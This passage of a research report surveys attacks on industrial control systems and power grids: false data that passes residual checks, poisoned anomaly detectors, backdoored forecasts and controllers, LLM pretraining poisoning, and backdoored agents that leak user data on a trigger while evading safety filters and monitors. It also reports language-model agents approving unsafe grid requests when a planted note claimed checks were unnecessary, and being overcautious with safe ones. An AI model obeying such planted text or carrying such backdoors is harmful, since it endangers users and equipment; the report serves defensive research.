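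Tsuboi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the true plant, the design method and the set of plausible models. Learning how the plant behaves may be easier than it sounds. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained neural networks on ten one-minute recordings of signals between a simulated motor and its controller. The networks predicted the motor's speed, which switched between 0 and 1 radian per second, with a typical error of about 0.004. But a motor is much simpler than a refinery, and the researchers assumed that the eavesdropper already knew the model's order, which is the number of past readings it needs.

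### Why a file cannot prove that it is clean

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that no test using only the data file can catch all of these alterations, though a better anomaly score might catch some.

Two plants each record temperature in protected storage and pressure in storage that an attacker can change. The first plant's file is genuine. In the second plant, heat makes the pressure gauge read too high by half the temperature, but an attacker has subtracted half the temperature from every stored pressure, which makes the file identical to the first. Any program that reads only the file must return the same result for both plants, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm. Knowing that the attacker changed at most one column does not help. Detection becomes possible with further assumptions, for example that a sufficiently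 long stretch of the recording is genuine.

Shinohara and colleagues also concluded that if an attacker could have written anything in the pressure column, that column doesn't rule out any possible plant. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee can therefore ignore the column without weakening the guarantee. They further concluded that no controller designed from the file alone can be guaranteed to keep pressure below a safety limit, so they recommend protected storage for every measurement that has a hard safety limit.

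Their own defence begins with a controller built only from the protected columns. It adds small random variations to the inputs and uses live measurements to learn how the protected and unprotected quantities are related. It uses that relationship to reconstruct almost all of the original recording, then switches to a controller that uses every column. The method requires enough protected sensors to determine the plant's full state. It also requires uncorrupted live readings, so it protects against poisoned training data but not corrupted operational data. Until the switch, the controller does not enforce limits on the unprotected quantities.

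### False readings that pass a grid's error check

The classic proof about false live data concerns power grids. A control centre receives many imperfect readings of power flows, and its software uses state estimation to find the grid condition that best fits them. Operators use the result to decide, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a line.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied the linear version of this calculation, known as the DC model, which engineers use as an approximation even for alternating-current grids. The readings *z* follow

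*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *x* contains the voltage angles and *e* the meter errors. A voltage angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage at one point in the grid relative to a reference point, and differences in angle drive the flow of power. The matrix *H* depends on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The software calculates the estimate *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, in which *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters.

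There are more readings than unknowns, so the software can check whether the readings agree. It computes the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the residual is larger than a threshold. This works well against a single broken meter, because its reading conflicts with the others.

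Suppose an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The estimate has moved by *c*, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold and however large *c* is.

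A grid with three substations, A, B and C, shows the effect. Three identical lines join them in a triangle, with a meter on each. In the DC model, the flow from B to A must equal the flow from B to C plus the flow from C to A. The meters read 61, 40 and 20 megawatts respectively, a mismatch of 1 megawatt. The alarm threshold in this example is 5.

| Readings (B to A, B to C, C to A) | Estimated flows | Size of residual | Alarm |
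|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 61, 40, 20 | 60.7, 40.3, 20.3 | 0.6 | No |
| One meter raised by 30: 91, 40, 20 | 80.7, 50.3, 30.3 | 17.9 | Yes |
| Two meters raised by 30: 91, 70, 20 | 90.7, 70.3, 20.3 | 0.6 | No |

In the last row, the attacker has changed the apparent voltage angle at B and adjusted the readings for both lines connected to it. An operator who sees the B to C line carrying 70 megawatts instead of 40 might reduce generation at B unnecessarily. An AI agent that relied on the same estimate could make the same mistake.

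### The access an attacker needs

Real control centres also meter the power that enters or leaves the grid at each substation, so in the triangle the attacker would have to falsify those three readings as well. A larger grid does not necessarily require many more false readings, because most substations connect directly to only a few others and a false angle at one affects only nearby meters. In a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues needed to change only four readings to introduce some undetected error, and typically about ten to introduce a chosen error at a particular point. An attacker who could not choose which meters to control would need between 30% and 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

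The attacker must also know *H*, which Liu and colleagues stress is difficult. The configuration changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations.

Later work has weakened the first of these barriers. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that the residual test on line flows in the DC model checks only whether the flows agree around each closed loop of lines, as in the triangle. An attacker who knows these loop rules can work out every undetectable attack without knowing the rest of *H*. A line that belongs to no loop has no such rule, so a false flow on that line alone would pass the test.

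Ordinary readings reveal information about the loop rules. Li and colleagues used only past flow readings from a simulated grid with 118 connection points and recovered more than 99% of the relevant structure with up to about 6% noise, and about 91% with 10% noise. They suggest that grid companies protect or withhold enough of the readings to prevent this reconstruction.

Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which make the attack harder. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility of Conducting AC False Data* (2025) describes some of the extra conditions, such as keeping the total power passing between the falsified area and the rest of the grid unchanged. Li and colleagues could construct nonlinear attacks when they knew the grid's layout, but whether past readings alone are enough remains an open question. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement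 system* (2026) states that an attacker who knows the control centre's current estimate can still avoid detection. It adds that even a detected attack can leave part of the grid unobservable, because the software has too few trustworthy readings left to estimate that part's condition.

*A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) tested whether an attack calculated from a linear model works on real control-centre software, which uses the nonlinear equations. The researchers connected the software to a virtual grid with 14 substations and tried to falsify the flow on a line with a nominal value of 260 megawatts. When they changed only that line's reading, the bad-data alarm went off once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. When they changed seven readings at five substations according to the linear model, they reached an error of 150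 megawatts without setting off the alarm. At an error of 200 megawatts, the software could no longer find a solution, which an operator would probably notice.

The false data also affected another part of the software, which warns of dangerous equipment failures. It gave 2 warnings before the attack and 27 at the largest undetected error. Those warnings might make an operator suspicious or lead them to "correct" a grid that was working normally.

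### From the equations to a working plant

These proofs establish what is possible under stated assumptions, so they can refute some security claims. A supplier cannot truthfully promise that its software can determine whether any given data file is clean, unless the software relies on protected data or assumptions about the attacker. Nor can a grid company treat a small residual as evidence that its readings have not been falsified. Both conclusions hold regardless of how often attacks occur.

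A company cannot judge its risk from these proofs, because the equations don't include the probability that an outsider will gain write access to a recording or that an employee will notice the change. Liu and colleagues point out that people usually take part in control-room decisions, and that experienced operators may notice something odd in an estimate that has passed every automatic test.

The equations also leave out the physical limits of equipment. In the heated tank with a loop of −1.5, a deviation of 0.1 degrees grows past 10 degrees in 12 steps and, in the equations, keeps growing forever. A real heater reaches full power, and an independent thermal cut-out may switch it off before anything breaks. The time available for someone to intervene depends on the length of a step, which the theorem does not specify. Those 12 steps take 12 seconds if the controller acts once a second,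 or half a day if it acts once an hour.

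## Experiments with poisoned training data

The proofs about poisoned recordings assume an attacker who calculates each alteration. Carelessness can also corrupt training data, for example when someone exports a month of plant readings and forgets that the plant was under attack for part of it. Researchers have tested models trained on both kinds of corrupted data. Most of these experiments only score the model. A few feed the model's output into a simulated plant or grid and record a resulting shutdown or higher cost, and one used a real robot.

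### Attack records in a water plant's normal data

An anomaly detector learns what a plant's normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings don't fit. The approach suits industry because normal readings are plentiful and recorded attacks are rare. But if the training data includes an attack, the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much poisoned training data affects such models. The experiments used recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down working plant at Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain about 450,000 records, 12% of them from deliberate attacks on the plant. Each record has 44 sensor readings and equipment states.

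The researchers trained eleven detectors on normal records and corrupted the training data in three ways. In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal record. In feature-noise injection, they added small random errors to some of the normal records. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. Adding attack records imitates a badly labelled or carelessly merged export, and adding errors imitates faults or tampering in the historian.

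They then set each detector's alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data and tested it on other clean data. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of attack records a detector catches (*R*) with the share of its alarms that are genuine (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flagged every record would catch every attack, but only 12% of its alarms would be genuine, so it would score about 0.22. The table shows eight of the eleven detectors.

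| Detector | How it judges a new record | Attack records missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | Directions to the nearest training records | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Nearest-neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Local density | How crowded its surroundings are | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
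| Sequence autoencoder | How well a neural network can reconstruct 30 records in a row | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine | Whether it falls inside a boundary around the normal data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Whether it follows the main patterns in the whole training set | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | How common each reading is on its own | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
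| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from other records | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At their worst, the first three detectors scored about the same as a detector that flags every record. Most of the decline came at the lowest contamination level. Random injection of 1% cut the angle-based detector's score from 0.87 to about 0.31 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to about 0.34. Each of the three missed more than 70% of attack records in at least one contaminated test. The isolation forest's score did not fall, and its rate of missed attacks stayed fairly stable.

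Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at low doses but badly damaged the same three detectors at higher doses. Noise had little effect on any detector, but the added errors were small, typically about 15% of a reading's usual variation.

### Why detectors that compare neighbours fail

The problem is easiest to see in the nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a new record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. Suppose the records from one attack lie 10 units away from every normal record. With clean training data, a new record from that attack scores about 10 and sets off the alarm. If the training data contains five similar attack records, the score drops almost to zero, however many thousands of normal records there are. The detectors in this group each trained on 50,000 records, so a 1% dose added about 500 attack records.

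The local-density detector compares the density of training records around a new record with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. A small cluster of attack records makes its own neighbourhood look ordinary. The angle-based detector relies on an isolated record's neighbours all lying in roughly the same direction from it, which stops being true when similar attack records surround it.

Principal component analysis instead finds patterns across the whole training set, and 1% of the records can hardly change them. The isolation forest builds each of its 100 decision trees from 256 randomly chosen records, of which only two or three would be poisoned at that dose. The scores fit this explanation, although Ozbek and colleagues did not test it separately.

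The isolation forest's score stayed stable under poisoning, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data, so an operator would gain little from that stability. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and the support vector machine as compromises, since both had moderate scores before poisoning, lost little after it and trained quickly.

The benchmark covers one plant. Its alarm thresholds came from clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which favours the defender because a bad export could easily corrupt that data too. The contamination was also simple, and an attacker who optimised the added records might do more damage.

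For most detectors, the benchmark split the records at random, which probably also exaggerates the effect because neighbouring seconds of the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. A plant whose detector was accidentally trained on one attack might keep more of its protection against a different one. The missed-attack rate also counts records rather than whole attacks, so a detector that misses 20% of records may still notice every attack within seconds. The benchmark measured only model scores, not the physical effects of missed alarms.

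### Detectors that keep learning

Equipment wears and operating conditions change, so some detectors retrain regularly on recent readings. Someone who controls a sensor can use this to change what the detector classifies as normal. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, considered an adversary who wants to report a low water level in a full tank, so that the controller overfills it. A sudden false reading would set off the alarm, so the adversary begins with slightly false readings, which the system accepts and adds to its training data. After retraining, the detector tolerates a larger error.

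In the simpler of the two methods, the adversary checks whether a pattern of readings halfway between the current pattern and the planned attack would raise an alarm. If so, the adversary tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the adversary sends the readings, waits for the detector to retrain, and moves closer. This continues until the detector accepts the full attack.

Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven SWaT attacks by altering recorded data. The simple method eventually hid all seven from an autoencoder that examined two consecutive records at a time. It hid six when the autoencoder examined 30 at a time, after between 5 and 39 rounds of false data. Across the experiments, the false data was often longer than the original training data. In a real plant, that would give operators more time to notice the poisoning and ordinary changes in the process more time to undo it.

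Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that this type of detector resisted all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. In the later experiments, a stricter alarm threshold made many attacks fail, which suggests how much the outcome depends on the detector's settings.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much false data they need. Ozbek and colleagues disabled some detectors with 1% contamination because nothing checked the added records. Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the system retrains only on data that has not triggered an alarm, which forces the adversary to proceed in small steps. A plant that retrains from historian files could similarly constrain an adversary by first running the files through an older, trusted detector.

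Another limitation of recorded data is that the plant cannot react to the false readings. *Practical Evaluation of ICS Attack Detectors Poisoning* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the work to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated plant shuts down if a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a safety limit. The adversary knew the whole system, could falsify one sensor's readings, and wanted to cause a shutdown without an early warning.

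In one attack, the adversary raised the reading of liquid flow out of a separator for nearly three hours. The controller partly closed a valve to reduce the flow, and liquid built up in the separator. When the false reading stopped, the measured flow was too low, so the controller opened the valve. Liquid rushed into the next vessel until the level there reached the safety limit and the plant shut down.

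Without poisoning, the detector issued 349 alerts during this attack. After five rounds of poisoning, it issued 71, all immediately before the shutdown. The other three attacks each triggered between 73 and 276 alerts without poisoning, and none after 4 to 11 rounds. All four attacks shut down the simulated plant, and its safety limits kept the physical consequences to lost production.

Preparation was difficult because each round of false data disturbed the plant and could shut it down too early. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict the plant's reactions and another to predict shutdowns. For one of the attacks, the shutdown model used 19,537 simulated cases. An adversary at a real plant could not rehearse this way without an accurate simulation. In separate tests on artificial signals, false data designed for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a different type of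 neural network, although it weakened the warning signal.

### Forecasts and learned controllers

A poisoned forecast can directly change what equipment does, whereas a poisoned detector only fails to warn people. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies such a forecast in a simulated local power network with 33 connection points. An attacker plants a backdoor in a forecasting model through its training data, and a trigger later makes the model produce a forecast the attacker has chosen. Conventional optimisation software then uses that forecast to schedule the network's equipment.

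In the simulated attack, a battery did not store enough energy in advance, so the network had to buy power when prices were highest. The network could make up for shortages by restricting electric vehicle charging, but this inconvenienced drivers and the network had to pay penalties. Operating costs rose, while the voltage control settings on a transformer and a bank of capacitors did not change.

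The harm also depends on the direction of the forecasting error. Tampering that makes past demand look higher leads a model to overestimate future demand, and the grid company pays for power it doesn't need. An underestimate is more dangerous because it can leave too little generation available. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates an attacker who lowers the recorded demand to cause a blackout.

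Some controllers use reinforcement learning instead of a separate forecast. They try actions, receive numerical rewards for good results, and gradually learn which actions to choose. An attacker who can interfere with the training can create a backdoor by inserting a trigger into some situations and rewarding the wrong action whenever the trigger appears. *UNIDOOR* (2025) describes tests of these backdoors on simulated control exercises. In one, the controller moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and activating the backdoor made the controller fail every time. In another, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far worse than choosing actions at random.

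The physics in these exercises is much simpler than that of industrial equipment. In most experiments of this kind, the attacker also controls everything the controller observes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) addresses this weakness with triggers that can be printed and placed in the real world. On a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the method consistently outperformed earlier backdoor attacks. With a printed trigger, an attacker who has poisoned the training would not need later access to the robot's software.

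Attackers can also delay traffic without poisoning the training data. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), false live reports alone raised the average wait at a traffic signal from 5.3 to 15.3 seconds.

### How many documents plant a backdoor

A waterworks can trace its own sensor records to their source, but if it buys an agent built on a large language model, much of the model's training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison.

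A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

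With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model for a particular purpose. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

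All the measured effects were changes in text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In another experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean data.

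### Backdoors in agents

Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did while completing a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in such agents, using a customer-service agent that handled retail orders and an agent that browsed websites. The backdoor was meant to make the agent leak the user's personal details or request to an outsider when a trigger appeared.

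| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Success when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Training traces | Supplies traces that pair the trigger with the leak | Nearly 100% in customer service, with 5% of traces poisoned |
| Environment where a developer collects traces | Hides instructions in web pages or tool results, so that a stronger "teacher" agent records the leak in its traces | 100% in customer service (5% poisoned), 92% on the web (2.3% poisoned) |
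| Base model | Publishes a model with a backdoor, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean traces | Over 90% in customer service, nearly 100% on the web |

The customer-service figures in the first two rows come from a model with 7 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in only 47% of cases when 5% of its traces were poisoned. According to Boisvert and colleagues, poisoning as few as 2% of traces could produce a backdoor that succeeded more than 80% of the time. The customer-service experiments used about 4,000 clean traces, so 2% would be about 80 traces, which one dishonest supplier could write.

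In the reported tests, the poisoned agents did not leak data without the trigger, and their task performance seemed to improve. The larger customer-service agent completed 23% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the completion rate to 42%, but a developer with only the poisoned data could not make that comparison.

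The backdoor could also carry over to a different job. After fine-tuning on poisoned retail traces, the larger model leaked data in 82% of triggered tests on airline bookings, while the smaller one did so in 1%.

The harm in all these tests was a data leak. A poisoned trace could instead pair the trigger with a command to change a set point, but Boisvert and colleagues did not test physical actions. Such an attack would fail if the agent's account were read-only.

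### Defences and the attacks they met

Several of these experiments included defences. Some apply to the training data or the training process, and others watch the finished model.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety filters that screen traces before training | Directly poisoned agent traces | Flagged at most 7% of poisoned traces, and up to 8% of clean ones |
| The same filters, watching the agent at work | Agents trained on poisoned traces | The leak still succeeded in 81% to 100% of cases |
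| A monitor of the model's internal activity | Agents built on a poisoned base model | Caught every attack, but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks |
| Three versions of GPT-5 judging the agent's actions | Backdoored agents | Web: caught 29% to 100%, with no false alarms. Customer service: caught 0% to 88%, with 34% to 89% false alarms |
| Two anomaly detectors, examining 2 and 22 records at a time | Gradual poisoning of artificial signals | The largest attack tested needed 62 rounds, compared with 8 and 5 against each detector alone |
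| Robust training that ignores the most unusual records | Attack records in SWaT data | F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.60 at worst |

The filters, Llama Firewall and Granite Guardian, check for signs such as attempts to override instructions or unethical behaviour. A leak through an apparently official logging tool may contain neither. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the action looks wrong only when compared with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. The monitor failed because it had learned normal activity from a different kind of task, so it treated ordinary airline bookings as suspicious.

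The defences for industrial detectors did better, partly because physical readings follow regular patterns. In the SWaT experiments, Kravchik and colleagues could reduce the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and the lower threshold forced the adversary to use smaller steps. Examining longer sequences also made poisoning harder, but lowered the detection score by 2% to 4%. These defences did not depend on secrecy, because the simulated adversary knew the detectors' settings and checked each round of false data against them.

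Robust training works when the poisoned records are a minority that looks different from the rest. The method in the table, minimum covariance determinant, estimates the centre and spread of the normal data after leaving out the worst-fitting records. It was less fragile than the methods that compare neighbours but had the lowest score of the eleven detectors on clean data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* applies a related idea to load forecasts, treating suspicious past values as outliers while fitting the model.

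None of these experiments tested provenance records, which log where each piece of data came from and who changed it. Boisvert and colleagues list such records as future work. Provenance records could expose an unknown supplier of traces or an edited historian file. They also provide outside information, which Shinohara and colleagues proved a data file alone cannot provide. They would not expose the gradual attack on a detector that keeps learning, because the false readings come from the right sensor at the right time and the historian stores them exactly as they arrived.

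## Simulated grids and control rooms run by AI agents

A language-model agent trained on clean data can still give a dangerous order if the readings, records or messages it works from are false. Researchers study this with simulated equipment because testing it on a working power grid would be reckless. They corrupt what the agents receive and count how often the equipment leaves its safe limits. Because they know the simulation's true state throughout, they can tell which orders were mistakes. Many of these experiments also test action gates, which check an agent's orders before the equipment carries them out.

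### A gate that tries each order on a copy of the grid

A gate can calculate the physical effect of an AI agent's order before releasing it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents such a gate for a standard test grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The agent can ask to change a generator's output, open a line or disconnect some customers. The gate applies the order to a simulated copy of the grid and rejects it if the result would split the grid, overload a line or generator, or cut off too many customers.

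This gate ignores the text that led to the order, so a cleverly worded message has no effect on it. Rafy ran 500 trials under attack, replacing the manipulated agent with a random program set to choose unsafe orders about 84% of the time. The program proposed 421 unsafe orders. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of them through, and the gate let through none.

However, the gate used the same simulated grid that Rafy used to label orders as unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the gate applied its own rules correctly. Rafy therefore repeated the test with a "real" grid that differed from the gate's copy.

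| Size of the error | Unsafe orders approved when real line limits were lower than in the copy | Unsafe orders approved when demand readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

If the copy lists a line's limit as 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80, the gate will approve an order that puts 90 megawatts on it. Errors in demand did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The percentages depend on line limits that Rafy invented for the experiment, typically 35% above each line's normal flow, so they are not estimates for a real grid.

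### When the agent and the gate share false evidence

The errors in Rafy's test were random or uniform, but an attacker can choose the errors that matter most. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied a gate that relies on the same readings and records as the agent. If that evidence is false, both can make the same mistake, as the agent and the person approving its pump orders did in the falsified tank sensor example. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure.

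Xia's experiment concerned a feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Solar units on a feeder raise the voltage around them, so the operator sometimes caps their output. An agent may later ask to lift the caps on a few units. The request is safe if the voltage everywhere on the feeder stays between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.

Xia added 26 solar units, with a total capacity of 8.13 megawatts, to a standard simulated feeder with 123 connection points. A simulated control room judged each request from imperfect data, and a separate program then checked the feeder's true voltage. Xia deliberately generated all 1,654 requests to fall near the voltage limit. About half would have pushed the highest voltage to between 105.05% and 106.5% of nominal, and the rest would have left it between 104% and 104.95%.

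Solar units' reports have an unusually strong influence on the control room's estimate of the grid's state. A feeder has few meters, so for most customers the control room relies on demand forecasts, which were typically wrong by 30% in this simulation. Solar units report their output much more precisely, so state estimation gives their reports a lot of weight, and few other measurements can contradict them. If someone falsifies a unit's report, the estimate shifts to fit it. For a typical solar unit, only 1% of a change in reported power remained as a mismatch between the report and the estimate, compared with 6.5% for a demand forecast. This leaves very little for bad-data detection to find, although some mismatch remains, unlike in the attacks that Liu and colleagues proved undetectable.

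Solar reports often travel through manufacturers' cloud services, where security researchers have found flaws. Xia assumed an attacker who controls every solar report and knows the operator's model and measurements, but cannot alter the operator's instruments or customers' smart meters.

Without an attack, a gate with bad-data detection approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Under attack, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. The false data was hard to notice because, in a typical case, it changed no reported solar voltage by more than about 0.5% and raised the alarm score by 0.9, when the score was about 30 below the threshold. An attacker who controlled only the units named in the request was easier to detect, but the gate still approved 39% of unsafe requests.

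### Checking requests against independent meters

Xia's alternative gate uses readings from four smart meters, sent to the control room through a separate channel. It adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total is above the limit. Otherwise, it applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial and checks whether the voltage rises as predicted.

Suppose the true voltage is 104.0% of nominal and a request would raise it by 1.3 points, to 105.3%. False solar reports have lowered the estimated voltage to 103.5%, so a gate that relies on the estimate predicts 104.8% and approves the request. The new gate uses a smart meter reading of 104.0%, so it correctly predicts 105.3% and refuses the request.

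| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| Same gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Also asks the solar units for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Also compares smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to smart-meter readings | 3% | 21% |
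| Same, followed by a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar units again was useless because the attacker falsified the second reading too. Comparing the smart meters with the estimate helped only partly. In the example, the two differ by half a percentage point, which is too little to trigger a reliable alarm because the meters are typically off by about 0.3%. The gate that worked uses the meter reading instead of the estimate, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping the discrepancy small.

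The choice of meters also matters. Xia's gate checks the places where it predicts the largest voltage rise, which depends mainly on the request. When it instead checked the places with the highest estimated voltage, the attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point so that the gate didn't check there, and unsafe approvals rose from about 3% to 15%.

In Xia's tests, feeding the extra readings into state estimation gave less protection than the direct check. With both methods tuned to refuse a similar share of safe requests, the version that used state estimation approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%. The false solar reports outweighed the four smart meters, which typically removed only 16% of the attacker's shift in the estimate. Giving all solar reports much less weight closed most of the gap, but the operator would need to know in advance which source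 to distrust.

### How much depends on being near the limit

Xia's gate refused 22% of safe requests. A meter that reads 0.3 points too high makes a request that would end at 104.8% look as if it would end at 105.1%, above the limit. Without the partial trial, the gate refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25 points of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end 0.75 to 1 point below it. An operator whose requests usually leave more room would see far fewer refusals. Xia intends the refused requests to go to a human operator.

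The 95% approval rate also depends on the experiment's design, because it was measured on unsafe requests near the voltage limit, with a well-informed attacker. A request that would push the voltage just above the limit needs only a small falsification to look safe. When the voltage is well below the limit, the same false data may have no physical effect because lifting the caps is safe anyway. The 95% figure therefore does not measure the share of a grid company's decisions that an attacker could corrupt.

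In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) found a much lower rate of harm under different conditions. They simulated a rural feeder run by a chain of three AI agents, which forecast demand and solar output, estimated voltages and dispatched equipment. They inserted errors into the work of the forecasting and estimation agents in 257 episodes, and only 3 led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatch agent's own errors. In the worst case, it confused a unit or scale and the voltage reached 106.7% of nominal. The inserted errors imitated an AI model's mistakes and were not chosen to cause the most damage, so an attacker would probably succeed more often than 3 times in 257. Still, the result shows that false data does not always reach the equipment.

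### Attacks designed for the new gate

Attackers adapt to defences, so Xia gave the attacker full knowledge of the new gate's rules and settings, including which meters the gate would read. The best attack got 87% of 143 new unsafe requests through.

The weakness was in how the gate predicted the voltage rise. It relied on each unit's own report to calculate how much more power that unit could produce. A unit running at 20% of its capacity could falsely report that it was near full power, and the gate would then predict little extra output and almost no rise in voltage. The smart meters gave the correct starting voltage, but the gate would add too small a rise to it.

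Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set. The best attack then got 20% of unsafe requests past the gate, compared with 78% for the gate that fed smart-meter readings into state estimation. Most of the unsafe requests that still got through would have exceeded the limit only slightly. The new gate approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed it by more than half a percent. The attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 candidate attacks for each request, so a more thorough search might find better ones.

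Wrong records also caused problems, even without an attacker. Most feeders carry power on three phases, and the operator's records list which one each solar unit uses. If that entry is wrong, the gate predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase. The smart meters don't fully solve this because the gate uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is measuring. With wrong phase labels, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12%. Large errors were easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, bad-data detection blocked every unsafe request, but also every safe one until someone corrected the records.

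### What the language models did

The gate tests did not depend on who made the request. In the next test, Xia had three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide whether to approve requests. The models had tools to run state estimation, predict the effect of a request, read smart meters, try part of the request and submit a decision. Xia did not tell them to check the estimate, and no gate limited what they could approve.

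The models usually checked anyway, reading smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes. Across 174 unsafe requests with false solar data, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request. The models were also cautious with safe requests, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could have. The simple program combined with Xia's gate released 96%.

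The models checked less reliably when the data included a note claiming that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar units rather than where the predicted rise was largest. Opus approved none. The gate blocked all three violations when Xia applied it to the same decisions.

Written instructions were not an effective substitute for the gate. With wrong phase labels, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus caused 4, 1 and 0 violations respectively in 23 unsafe cases. After Xia added the checking rules to their prompts, the figures were 1, 4 and 2. These differences could be due to chance, but they show no overall improvement.

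In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Xia then made it compulsory, so the grid carried out only approvals the gate had verified. This did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku's total rose from 10 to 12 and Sonnet's from 11 to 14, though these increases could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase-label errors.

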